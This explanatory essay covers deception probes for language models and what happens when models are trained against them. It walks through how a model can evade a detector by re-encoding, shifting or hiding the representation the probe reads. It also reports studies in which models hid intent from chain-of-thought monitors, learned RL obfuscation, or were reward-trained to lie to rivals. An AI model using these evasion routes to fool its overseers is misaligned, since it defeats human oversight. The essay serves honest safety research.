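# Causal and merely correlated deception detectors when models are trained against them

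## What a deception probe is and what training against one means

A deception detector scores a language model's output, or the computation behind it, for deception. It can be accurate because it detects what makes the model deceive, or because it detects something that merely correlates with deception. Why should the difference matter once a developer trains the model against the detector?

Deception here means output that conveys something the model represents as false, so a model that repeats an error it has no reason to doubt is mistaken rather than deceptive. Individual studies use narrower working definitions. Researchers first built detectors as monitors, because a model could write harmless-looking text that doesn't reflect what is happening inside it. More recently, several groups have used a detector's score in training to try to make models more honest. A model can satisfy such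 training either by deceiving less or by evasion, in which the detector's score falls without a matching fall in deception. One argument holds that the outcome depends on what the detector reads. Understanding that argument requires knowing what the detector computes and how its score reaches the model.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. The lists of numbers a network computes along the way are its activations. The most important activations here are those in the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate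 in two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read them. A vector from the middle of the stack holds intermediate results of the model's computation, so a researcher can check it for signs of deception.

The usual instrument is a linear probe. It takes the vector h from one layer and computes

s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. (In a large model h has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.) Adding a threshold turns the probe into a detector: with a threshold of 0, this activation counts as deceptive. Researchers commonly choose w and b by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), or 0.82 in the example, and looks for the weights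 that make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible. Nothing in that procedure asks whether the model itself makes any use of what the probe picks up.

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h extends along it. Changing h at right angles to w therefore leaves the score the same. For example, the activation (4, −1, −0.5) differs from the one above in two of its three entries but also scores 1.5.

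### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores four deceptive responses at 5, 4, 3 and 1, and five honest ones at 3.5, 1.5, 0, −1 and −2. With a threshold of 2.5, it flags three of the four deceptive responses (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five honest ones (a false positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 3.75 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

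AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the deceptive response scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC also depends on which honest responses are included. Without the one that scored 3.5, it rises to 15/16, or about 0.94, even though the detector is the same. A low false positive rate can mislead in a similar way, because it holds only for the kind of honest text it was measured on. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million honest responses.

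### One probe from start to finish

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The probe's training data are deliberately simple. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on this probe and describes the recipe in detail.

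The researcher feeds the model a factual statement twice, as though it were the model's own reply. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researcher discards the last five tokens of the reply, so that a sentence about the blue whale ends at "The blue whale is the", before it is clear whether the whale is the largest mammal or the smallest. The remaining words are identical in both copies, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. The researcher then uses logistic regression to find the direction in the residual stream that best separates the two sets of activations.

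The labels record which instruction came before the text, and the model itself never lies in the training data. The method rests on the assumption that an instruction to deceive puts the model into much the same state as deception in other circumstances does.

To judge a new response, the researcher averages the scores of its tokens. Because the score is linear, this equals the score of the average activation. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long answer. If five tokens out of a hundred score 4 and the other 95 score −0.5, the mean is about −0.28, so a threshold of 0 does not flag the response. Apollo Research's summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists common failures of the probe, including cases in which the token scores look reasonable but the mean is still wrong.

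Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted the probe to truncated sentences on topics such as whales, then tested it in much richer settings. In one, the model trades on inside information and conceals it. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe transferred strikingly well. Its AUROC for separating honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

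However, the choice of ordinary chat for the 1% matters. Apollo Research reports that the probe fires far less on chat unrelated to deception, which it takes as a sign that the probe may partly detect text *related to* deception, not only deceptive text. The probe also fires on honest confessions of earlier deception, which fits that reading, and on at least one plainly honest response that the researchers could not easily explain. A variant trained on role-playing scenarios separated honest from deceptive responses well but could not tell deceptive responses from ordinary chat. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence.

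The recipe also does not work equally well on every model and dataset. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and measured a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than the reverse. Across 2,000 probes they trained with different settings, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

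### How a detector enters training

Training adjusts a model's weights in steps to lower a number called the loss. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, which gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. A detector can affect this process at several points, which differ in how much information about the detector reaches the weights.

The most direct way is to put the score into the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, worked with toxic language and not deception, but their formula is typical:

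total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the activations, and λ is its weight in the loss. The gradient passes through the probe into the model. For a linear score, the derivative with respect to the activation is w, so the penalty's gradient pushes the activation along −w, the direction that lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses a version with a margin, max(0, 1 + s), which stops pushing the score down once it reaches −1. An activation that scores 1.5 has a penalty of 2.5. A second term in the paper's loss penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on benign instructions.

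A developer can instead use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The gradient then need not pass through the probe at all. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. In simplified form, if the penalty is the average score over responses y to a prompt x, its gradient is

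E[ s · ∇ log π(y|x) ] + E[ ∇s ]

where E stands for the average over responses and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y. The first term changes how often the model gives each response. The second changes the score of a response whose words stay the same. Passing gradients through the probe keeps both terms; detaching the score, as engineers call it, keeps only the first.

Suppose a model answers a question deceptively 60% of the time, with a score of 3, and honestly 40% of the time, with a score of −1. The average score is 1.4. The first term acts on the percentages, and can bring the average down to −1 by making the model give up the deceptive answer. The second term acts on the scores, and can bring the average down to −1 by lowering the deceptive answer's score from 3 to −1, even if the model still deceives 60% of the time.

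Detaching does not keep those scores fixed, though, as Fel and colleagues point out. The same weights produce both the answers and the activations, so an update that changes the percentages also changes the activations the probe reads next. Whether the scores can change depends on which model the probe reads. It may read the model in training, a frozen copy of that model from before training, or a separate model that processes the same text. In *Features as Rewards*, which aimed to reduce hallucination, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reward probes that read a frozen copy of the original Gemma-3-12B-IT while a second copy trained. With a frozen copy, a given text always receives the same score, and the model in training can change its reward only by writing something else.

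The detector can also stay out of the training loop and only help label the data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this arrangement, which they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). They count a response as deceptive when the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. They assumed careful, expensive labels for 5% of the examples, fitted a logistic regression to the middle layer's residual stream on those, and ran it on the rest. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and unflagged ones go to a cheap labeller who prefers the deceptive responses.

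The experiments replace the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that it catches. A standard formula for paired comparisons converts these rewards into preference labels, so that an undetected lie is preferred to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but its own formula and rewards yield 12%.) The model then trains on these preferences, either directly or through a separate reward model that predicts them. No gradient passes through the detector, but its mistakes affect the labels. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to lie, since an undetected lie earns the highest reward. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) added a cheaper variant that rejects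 every flagged response without asking an expert, which also penalises honest responses that the detector flags by mistake.

### Frozen and adaptive detectors

With any of these methods, the developer must also decide whether to update the detector as the model changes. A frozen detector keeps the same w and b throughout. This is different from reading a frozen copy of the model, since a frozen probe can read activations that change with every update. An adaptive detector is updated along with the model. Libon and colleagues compare a frozen probe with two adaptive ones. After each model update, one trains for a few more steps from its current weights, and the other is retrained from scratch. To refit the continuously updated probe, they run the original labelled responses through the current model, so only the activations change.

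The case for updating the probe during training is that a probe fitted to the old activations may stop tracking the behaviour once the model represents things differently. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, expects that repeatedly retraining the probe pushes the model to become unreadable by probes in general, whereas after training against a frozen probe one can probably fit a new probe that works. He presents this as an intuition that needs testing, and grants that retraining the probe would probably make the training itself more effective. A commenter on the essay objected that when a model moves information from one linear direction to another, this is no particular sign that it will next move the information beyond the reach of linear probes.

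## The argument that a causal detector is harder to evade

If a detector reads the very thing that makes a model deceive, it seems that training can't lower the detector's score without making the model more honest. With R standing for what the detector reads, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector's score depends on a representation R in the model's activations.
2. The model's deception depends on R.
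3. Training lowers the score by changing R.
4. Changing R therefore lowers deception.

Suppose the detector instead measures a correlate, S. Training still lowers the score by changing S, but the second premise is now false, because the deception depends on something that S merely accompanies. Training can therefore reduce the score to zero while the model deceives as often as before. Such a detector is easy to build by accident, since fitting selects whatever separates the labelled examples.

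### Observing a representation and setting it

A probe's accuracy comes from observation. If most responses with a high S are deceptive, then P(D | S = high), the probability of deception (D) given that S is high, is large, and a detector that reads S will do well. This doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed S. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, for example, but holding the needle up doesn't affect the weather. Causal inference uses the do-operator to describe such changes. P(D | do(S = low)) is the probability of deception when somebody forces S to be low and changes nothing else, except what S itself affects.

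R is causally relevant to deception when P(D | do(R = r)) varies with r. A researcher can check this in a language model by overwriting R at one layer and then running the remaining layers. Unlike training, this does not change the model's weights.

### Causal Goodhart

Wehner and Fritz describe a general worry that a monitor may stop being reliable once models are trained against it. They treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

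Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law. Two of them need only selection. Picking the highest-scoring options also picks those that scored high by luck, and extreme scores may come from conditions in which the old relationship between score and goal never held. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the system to improve the score and the intervention changes how the score relates to the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure to pursue their own goals.

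Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three cases, and each has a counterpart in training against a detector. In the first, the intervention changes only the metric, as when a teacher alters grades without changing what pupils have learned. Penalising a correlate of deception is similar, because it changes the correlate but not the deception. In the second, the intervention changes a link in the causal chain from the goal to the metric. If deception leaves a later trace in the activations and the probe reads that trace, erasing it improves the score but may not affect the deception. In the third, the intervention changes a shared cause of the goal and the metric. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill raises the results of two different tests at once. The pupils may be better off, but the two tests now agree less, because the remaining differences come from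 other things. Similarly, training that removes a shared cause of deception and the detector's score could make the model more honest but leave the detector less informative about any remaining deception.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regulator's action alone is enough to break the relationship, even when the regulator understands the system correctly. A developer who knows for certain that a detector measures a cause of deception is therefore not protected from this failure.

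*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning example involving reward models, which are networks that predict how good people will judge an answer to be. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Length is related to quality here as S is related to deception.

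### An example with two numbers

Suppose that a model's activations at some layer consist of two numbers, (c, s). Later layers use c to compute a tendency to lie, t = 2c, and the model lies when t is above 1. They don't use s to compute t, but c and s are either both 1 or both 0 on every prompt in the data. One detector reads c, another reads s, and each flags values above 0.75. Both classify these data perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so only an intervention can distinguish them. On a prompt where the model lies, setting s to 0 leaves t at 2, while setting c to 0 reduces t to 0.

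Training against the detector that reads s lowers s from 1 to 0. The detector stops flagging anything, but the model lies exactly as before. Training against the detector that reads c lowers c from 1 to 0, and if the later layers stay fixed, the tendency to lie falls from 2 to 0. In that case, the argument for causal detectors holds.

Most training also changes the later layers. Then c can halve to 0.5 while the weight that later layers apply to it doubles from 2 to 4. The tendency stays at 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the score drops below the threshold. A constant shift has the same effect if earlier layers write c − 1 in place of c and later layers add the 1 back. The model can also store the old value of c in a third number, k. If later layers read k instead, c can fall to 0 without reducing the tendency to lie. The table gives the results for the detector that reads c.

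| State of the model | Score when it lies | Score when it is honest | Tendency to lie, on prompts where it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c halved, later weight doubled | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c shifted down by 1, later layers compensate | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| c copied to k, then removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three changes lower the scores of lies below the threshold. After the halving or the shift, lies still score above honest answers, so a new threshold would repair the detector. After the copying, the score does not distinguish lies from honest answers, although a refitted probe could find k. Because later layers now read k, changing c has no effect on the lying, so the detector no longer reads a cause.

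Manheim and Garrabrant describe something close to this under the name of the cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Under an incentive, an agent finds some further cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when the regulator chose the metric, and changes that. The later weight of 2 and the offset of 0 were constants when somebody fitted the detector. (Gradient descent needs no intention to change them. It adjusts every weight it is allowed to adjust.)

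The argument has a gap because its second premise is about interventions on a model with fixed weights, while its third is about a process that changes the weights. Causal relevance at the current weights is therefore not enough to support the conclusion.

### The premise about cost

The penalty on c pushes c down, but by itself it does not push the later weight in either direction. The later layers therefore compensate only if some other part of the training rewards lying.

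Suppose the detector's penalty adds c to the loss, and human raters' preference for the model's false answers adds (t − 2)². On a prompt where the model lies, the loss before training is 1 + 0 = 1. If the model becomes honest, c and t are both 0 and the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If it halves c and doubles the later weight, the loss is 0.5, and with a hidden copy it is 0. Honesty therefore gives the highest loss. If the raters don't prefer the false answers, the detector is just as causal, but the loss is only c. Training then brings c down to 0, nothing pushes the later layers to compensate, and the model stops lying.

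Real networks also pay something for re-encoding. It requires coordinated changes in several layers, and those changes can disturb other computations that use the same weights. Call this cost r, and call d the amount that honesty adds to the rest of the loss, which is 4 in the example. The argument then needs a further premise, namely that d is less than r:

5. Becoming honest costs training less than re-encoding R.

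A model can erase s and keep lying without changing anything else, so evasion is very easy. To hide c and keep lying, it must also change its later layers. Causal relevance therefore tends to raise r, which is a real advantage, but one of degree. Other things can raise r too. If the model needs s for other work, such as understanding stories about liars, erasing s would damage that work, and a detector reading s might be harder to evade than one reading a cause that only one later layer uses.

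*Deep Deceptiveness* raises a different difficulty for the second premise. It argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving people would advance an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is generally good at exploiting useful facts can arrive at deception by combining steps that don't look deceptive in isolation. In the notation of the example, the tendency to lie might be 2c + 2g, where g comes from general-purpose planning and happens to be 0 throughout the training data. Then c is a cause of lying, and removing it stops the lies that the developer can see, but the model lies again, without any re-encoding, as soon as it meets a situation where g is 1. The second premise would have to cover every route to deception that training rewards, including those that never pass through R.

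### The path of least resistance

Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, offers a way to judge when the premise about the difficulty of evasion is likely to hold. He writes that any term added to the loss creates pressure to find a way to break it, but that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If breaking the intervention is the only way to do well on the task, the intervention has to be very robust. If there is a desirable alternative, the intervention only has to be more robust than the alternative is "dispreferred", which Nanda considers a much lower bar. In the terms above, r needs to exceed d, so a modest r is enough when honesty is only slightly dispreferred. Nanda reports that his work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concept directions during training, suggests that this somewhat works.

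So Nanda's point supports the premise in some settings and counts against it in others. The training task matters at least as much as the detector. A developer can lower d without changing the detector, for example by correcting the raters who reward false answers.

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of the unfavourable case in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate would get better at mathematics but also start talking like a pirate. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because every example still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (the algorithm that computes the gradients). He grants that simply passing gradients through a probe leads the model to fool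 the probe.

The July 2026 review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* uses the same consideration to explain why experiments had different results. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the behaviour their probes detected, so no honest response could earn a high reward, and the models learned to evade the probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained a model to hallucinate less. Honesty was easy in that case, since a model can state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance, and their probes kept working. The premise about difficulty predicts this difference. However, the comparison was made after the fact, and the studies differ in other ways too. For example, Prasad, Watts and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to compute the reward.

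Comparing d with r also ignores the path that training takes. Gradient descent takes small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at that point, so it favours changes that are easy to begin over changes that would be better in the end. The pseudonymous writer williawa builds on this in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like* "training on interp", arguing that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is probably a complicated behaviour involving much of the network, while a probe reads a single direction. When the probe's score is part of the loss, slightly rotating one representation is much quicker than rebuilding large circuits, so williawa expects training against the probe to fail. If that is right, r is low even for many causal detectors, at least when gradients pass through them.

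williawa expects better results when the score enters only as a reward. Suppose that an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 responses. Almost all of the other 16 escaped the flag because the model really did behave well, and only a few because the probe failed. Reinforcement learning makes the unflagged responses more likely, so at first it mostly reinforces good behaviour.

At this stage, the probe works because it is accurate, and an accurate correlate would work as well, because among the responses the model already gives, those with a low s also have a low c. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of selection from intervention. Choosing among existing responses relies on the existing correlation, whereas pushing directly on the activations can break it. Whether a detector is causal or merely correlated should therefore matter most when gradients pass through it.

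The advantage of selection can disappear as training continues. Suppose one of the 16 unflagged responses is a lie that the probe missed, and the raters' preference for false answers doubles the ratio of such lies to honest answers in each round of training. The ratio rises from 1:15 to 16:15 after four rounds, so most of the unflagged responses are then lies. If the raters had no such preference, the ratio would stay at 1:15, so the outcome again depends on how much reward the model gives up by being honest.

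Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the same sequence in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that fooling the monitor is the optimal solution for the model, but is harder to find than behaving well. The model therefore stops misbehaving after a little optimisation and learns to misbehave unnoticed only after much more. A short training run could thus seem to confirm the premise that a causal detector is hard to evade, even if a longer run would refute it.

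### Whether to train on internals at all

The best-known objection to training against detectors applies whether a detector reads a cause of deception or only a correlate. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly optimises for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In the example above, the first happens when c falls while the later weight stays at 2, and the second when c falls while the later weight rises. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much of each to expect, and the case for causal detectors is in effect a claim about that proportion. williawa accepts Yudkowsky's statement but replies that different methods may reduce misalignment and interpretability at vastly different rates.

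Mowshowitz turns the objection into a rule. Developers should train only on an AI's output, never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method, because they rely on those techniques to find out that the model is misbehaving. He extends the rule to indirect use, arguing that a monitor's findings exert some optimisation pressure if they affect the model in any way, even by prompting a developer to repair a flawed training task.

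Mowshowitz was responding to research on written reasoning. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a language model monitored the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem, and training penalised the "bad thoughts" it found. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models hid their intent. This is good evidence of the danger, but it doesn't directly show that the same would happen with activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training against activation probes is different because researchers can hold back probes fitted on other data or at other layers, and can fit new probes after training. A monitor of the written reasoning, however, will not catch a computation that has moved out of the text and into the activations.

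Another justification for the rule holds even if premise 5 is true. Before training, a low score from a good detector is evidence of honesty, but after training against that detector, an honest model and a model with a hidden copy of c both score 0. Training may have made the model honest, but the developer can't use this detector to find out.

This is the argument for a held-out detector, one not used in training. Matt MacDermott illustrates it with numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned would pass. A developer who trains models normally and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model. Suppose instead that the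 developer adds a training penalty for failing the test, and that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes. Then the penalty will probably just turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and the chance of getting an aligned model will stay at about 10%.

MacDermott compares this with trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence would find one, but advertising the test and the prize in advance would attract people who simply look up the translation.

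Assuming that passing and failing models lie close together is equivalent to assuming that r is near zero. Someone who thinks causal detectors are harder to evade would reject that assumption, and if they are right, the penalty could do better than 10%. Discarding failures also requires more training. With MacDermott's figures, 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes.

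A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, shows how much better the penalty would have to do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test times how much likelier aligned models are to pass. In MacDermott's example that is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. If training against the test makes it worthless, the multiplier drops from 9 to 1, but training still comes out ahead if it makes more than half of all models aligned. The reply adds that even when two models have similar weights, training won't necessarily move from one to the other, because the original loss may already favour one of them. If that loss gives misaligned models that fail the test a 10-unit advantage, an extra 1-unit incentive to pass may change little. If it favours neither, that incentive could turn failing models into passing ones.

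Nanda defends research on using internals in training, but does not claim that frontier developers should adopt it. He argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched. He also doubts that there is much to lose, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. A commenter answered that developers need something further upstream to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals, but after training directly on internals, the internals themselves may have become obscure. Nanda replied that internals are a large category, and that non-linear probes may work where linear ones have failed.

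If he is right, a developer could train with some tools and test with others. McGrath proposes using tools that need little compute during training, and slower, more expressive ones for a thorough examination before release. He concedes that interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so one change in the model might defeat several tools together. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly concludes that developers should probably put some proxies into training and keep others for evaluation. This split would work poorly if both detectors read the same R. In the example above, any held-out detector that reads c fails along with the one used in training, even if it was built from very different data.

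*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that the danger comes from repetition. Training for capabilities creates new bad behaviours, training against the detector removes the visible ones, and after many cycles only the well-hidden ones are left. The essay therefore allows a single round of training on interpretability if no capabilities training follows.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but defends a different architecture, modelled on the brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must somehow read beliefs. But on Byrnes's account, the brain stores desires separately from beliefs, and the resulting reward updates the desires without directly updating the beliefs.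 A detector that reads the beliefs would therefore create no gradient that undermines it. Byrnes's design deliberately makes premise 3 of the argument false. Training can't directly change R, so it has to lower the score some other way.

He later added the correction that if the system already contains a plan to deceive in a way the detector misses, and happens to act on it, the reward will make that plan more common. Language models also lack the separation between beliefs and desires that his scheme needs. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the model partly provides this separation.

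Sources also disagree about whether it is worse to train against a probe by passing gradients through it or by reinforcement learning. williawa ranks the gradient method as the least favourable. A commenter on Nanda's essay expected reinforcement learning to be worse, because gradients through one probe will probably disable only that probe, while evasion learned from rewards would generalise to others. Nanda replied that he would rather see the experiments. Both views could be right, since williawa's is about how soon evasion begins and the commenter's is about how far it spreads.

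Nanda's worry about repeatedly retrained probes fits the same framework. Any of the three changes in the example is enough to evade a frozen probe. A retrained probe would adjust to the halving and the shift, and would follow c to its new location in k, so each round of retraining removes an easy means of evasion and raises r. But if d is still larger than r, training continues until it produces an encoding that no linear probe can read. When a commenter doubted that last step, he replied that continued retraining puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable" itself.

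## Why an accurate probe may read a correlate

In the example with two numbers, c and s had the same value on every prompt, so nothing in the data favoured a probe that reads the cause. Real data are messier, but even if c separates lies from honest answers perfectly and s does not, fitting a probe may not settle on c. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, even for a setting that they designed to favour the probe.

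### A feature the probe does not need

Kumar and colleagues split a representation into concept features, which change when the concept in the input changes, and other features, which belong to a different task. When they call a feature causal, they mean that the input's concept affects the feature, not that the feature affects the model's behaviour. But their proof uses only geometry, so it applies equally to c and s.

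Under three main assumptions, a probe that maximises the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) always puts some weight on features other than the concept features. First, the concept features and the other features occupy separate coordinates. Second, the concept features alone separate the classes perfectly with a linear boundary. Third, the other features separate the classes on the few examples closest to the boundary of a clean probe, meaning one that uses only the concept features. Elsewhere the other features may be useless or even misleading.

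Tilting the clean probe's boundary slightly moves the nearest examples further from it, because the other features agree with the label on those examples. More distant examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that a small enough tilt still increases the margin. The clean probe therefore does not have the largest possible margin.

Suppose two lies have activations (c, s) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two honest answers have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Across these four examples, s alone detects lies no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that scores c alone classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that scores c + s also classifies them correctly, with every example √2 (about 1.41) from the boundary. No other direction gives a larger margin, so the maximum-margin probe weights s as heavily as c.

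Most deception probes use logistic regression instead. Kumar and colleagues point out that on separable data, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if it trains for long enough. Researchers usually stop earlier and penalise large weights, but training pushes the probe towards s from the start. With weights of (1, 0) in the example, the nearer lie contributes 0.27 towards raising the weight on s, while the further one contributes 0.05 towards lowering it, because examples near the boundary contribute most to the gradient.

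Critics of probing had already argued that a probe will use correlated features when they improve its accuracy. Here they don't improve it, since both probes score 100%, and accuracy on these data can't distinguish the two. The same thing could happen in a deception dataset if the mildest lies all came from role-play and the most lie-like honest answers all came from ordinary chat. The probe would then give role-play some weight, even if every lie were detectable without it.

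A detector that reads a cause can therefore be as easy to evade during training as one that doesn't. A lie at (1, 1) scores 2. Moving s from 1 to −1 lowers the score to 0, the boundary, and moving s any further takes the score below it, without changing c or the lying.

The mixture also causes problems when someone tries to remove a concept by deleting the direction a probe found. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses profession and ignores gender. Suppose a gender probe's score is p + g, where p is the profession feature and g the gender feature, and two people with the same profession have (p, g) values of (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Deleting the probe's direction changes these to (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). A classifier that uses only the sign of p treated the two people alike before the deletion and now separates them by gender. A change in behaviour after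 such a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model was using the concept.

### When the truth and the expected answer are the same label

Margins explain how a correlate gets part of the weight. The problem is harder when two quantities agree on every example used to fit the probe, because the labels then don't determine which one it measures. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a small game to study this case.

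The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and each prompt sets anew which letter means 0 and which means 1, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which letter the model is about to write. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were only instructed to deceive rivals.

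A researcher who wants a truth probe might fit it on ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest. But on every ally trial the true bit is also the answer the game prescribes, so the probe could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement of labels "perfect aliasing". Only rival trials can distinguish a truth probe from a prescribed-answer probe, because there the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth.

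The ambiguity has an exact consequence. Fitting a probe to the truth on ally trials and fitting one to the prescribed answer use the same activations and the same labels, so they produce the same weights and the same scores. On rival trials, the truth AUROC is the chance that a trial with bit 1 scores above a trial with bit 0. The prescribed-answer AUROC is the chance that a trial with bit 0 scores above a trial with bit 1, because the prescribed answers are reversed. One of these must happen in every pair (a tie counts as half for each), so

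AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the truth AUROC is 0.25 and the other AUROC is 0.75. Jayabahu confirmed the identity at 751 combinations of model and layer, but only to check the code, since the identity follows from the labels alone.

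A truth probe with an AUROC near 0 is thus also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC near 1. Jayabahu found such a probe in Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning, when the model gave false answers to every rival evaluated. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had a mean truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The table gives some of the results.

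| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC on rivals, fitted on allies | Truth AUROC on rivals, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
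| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

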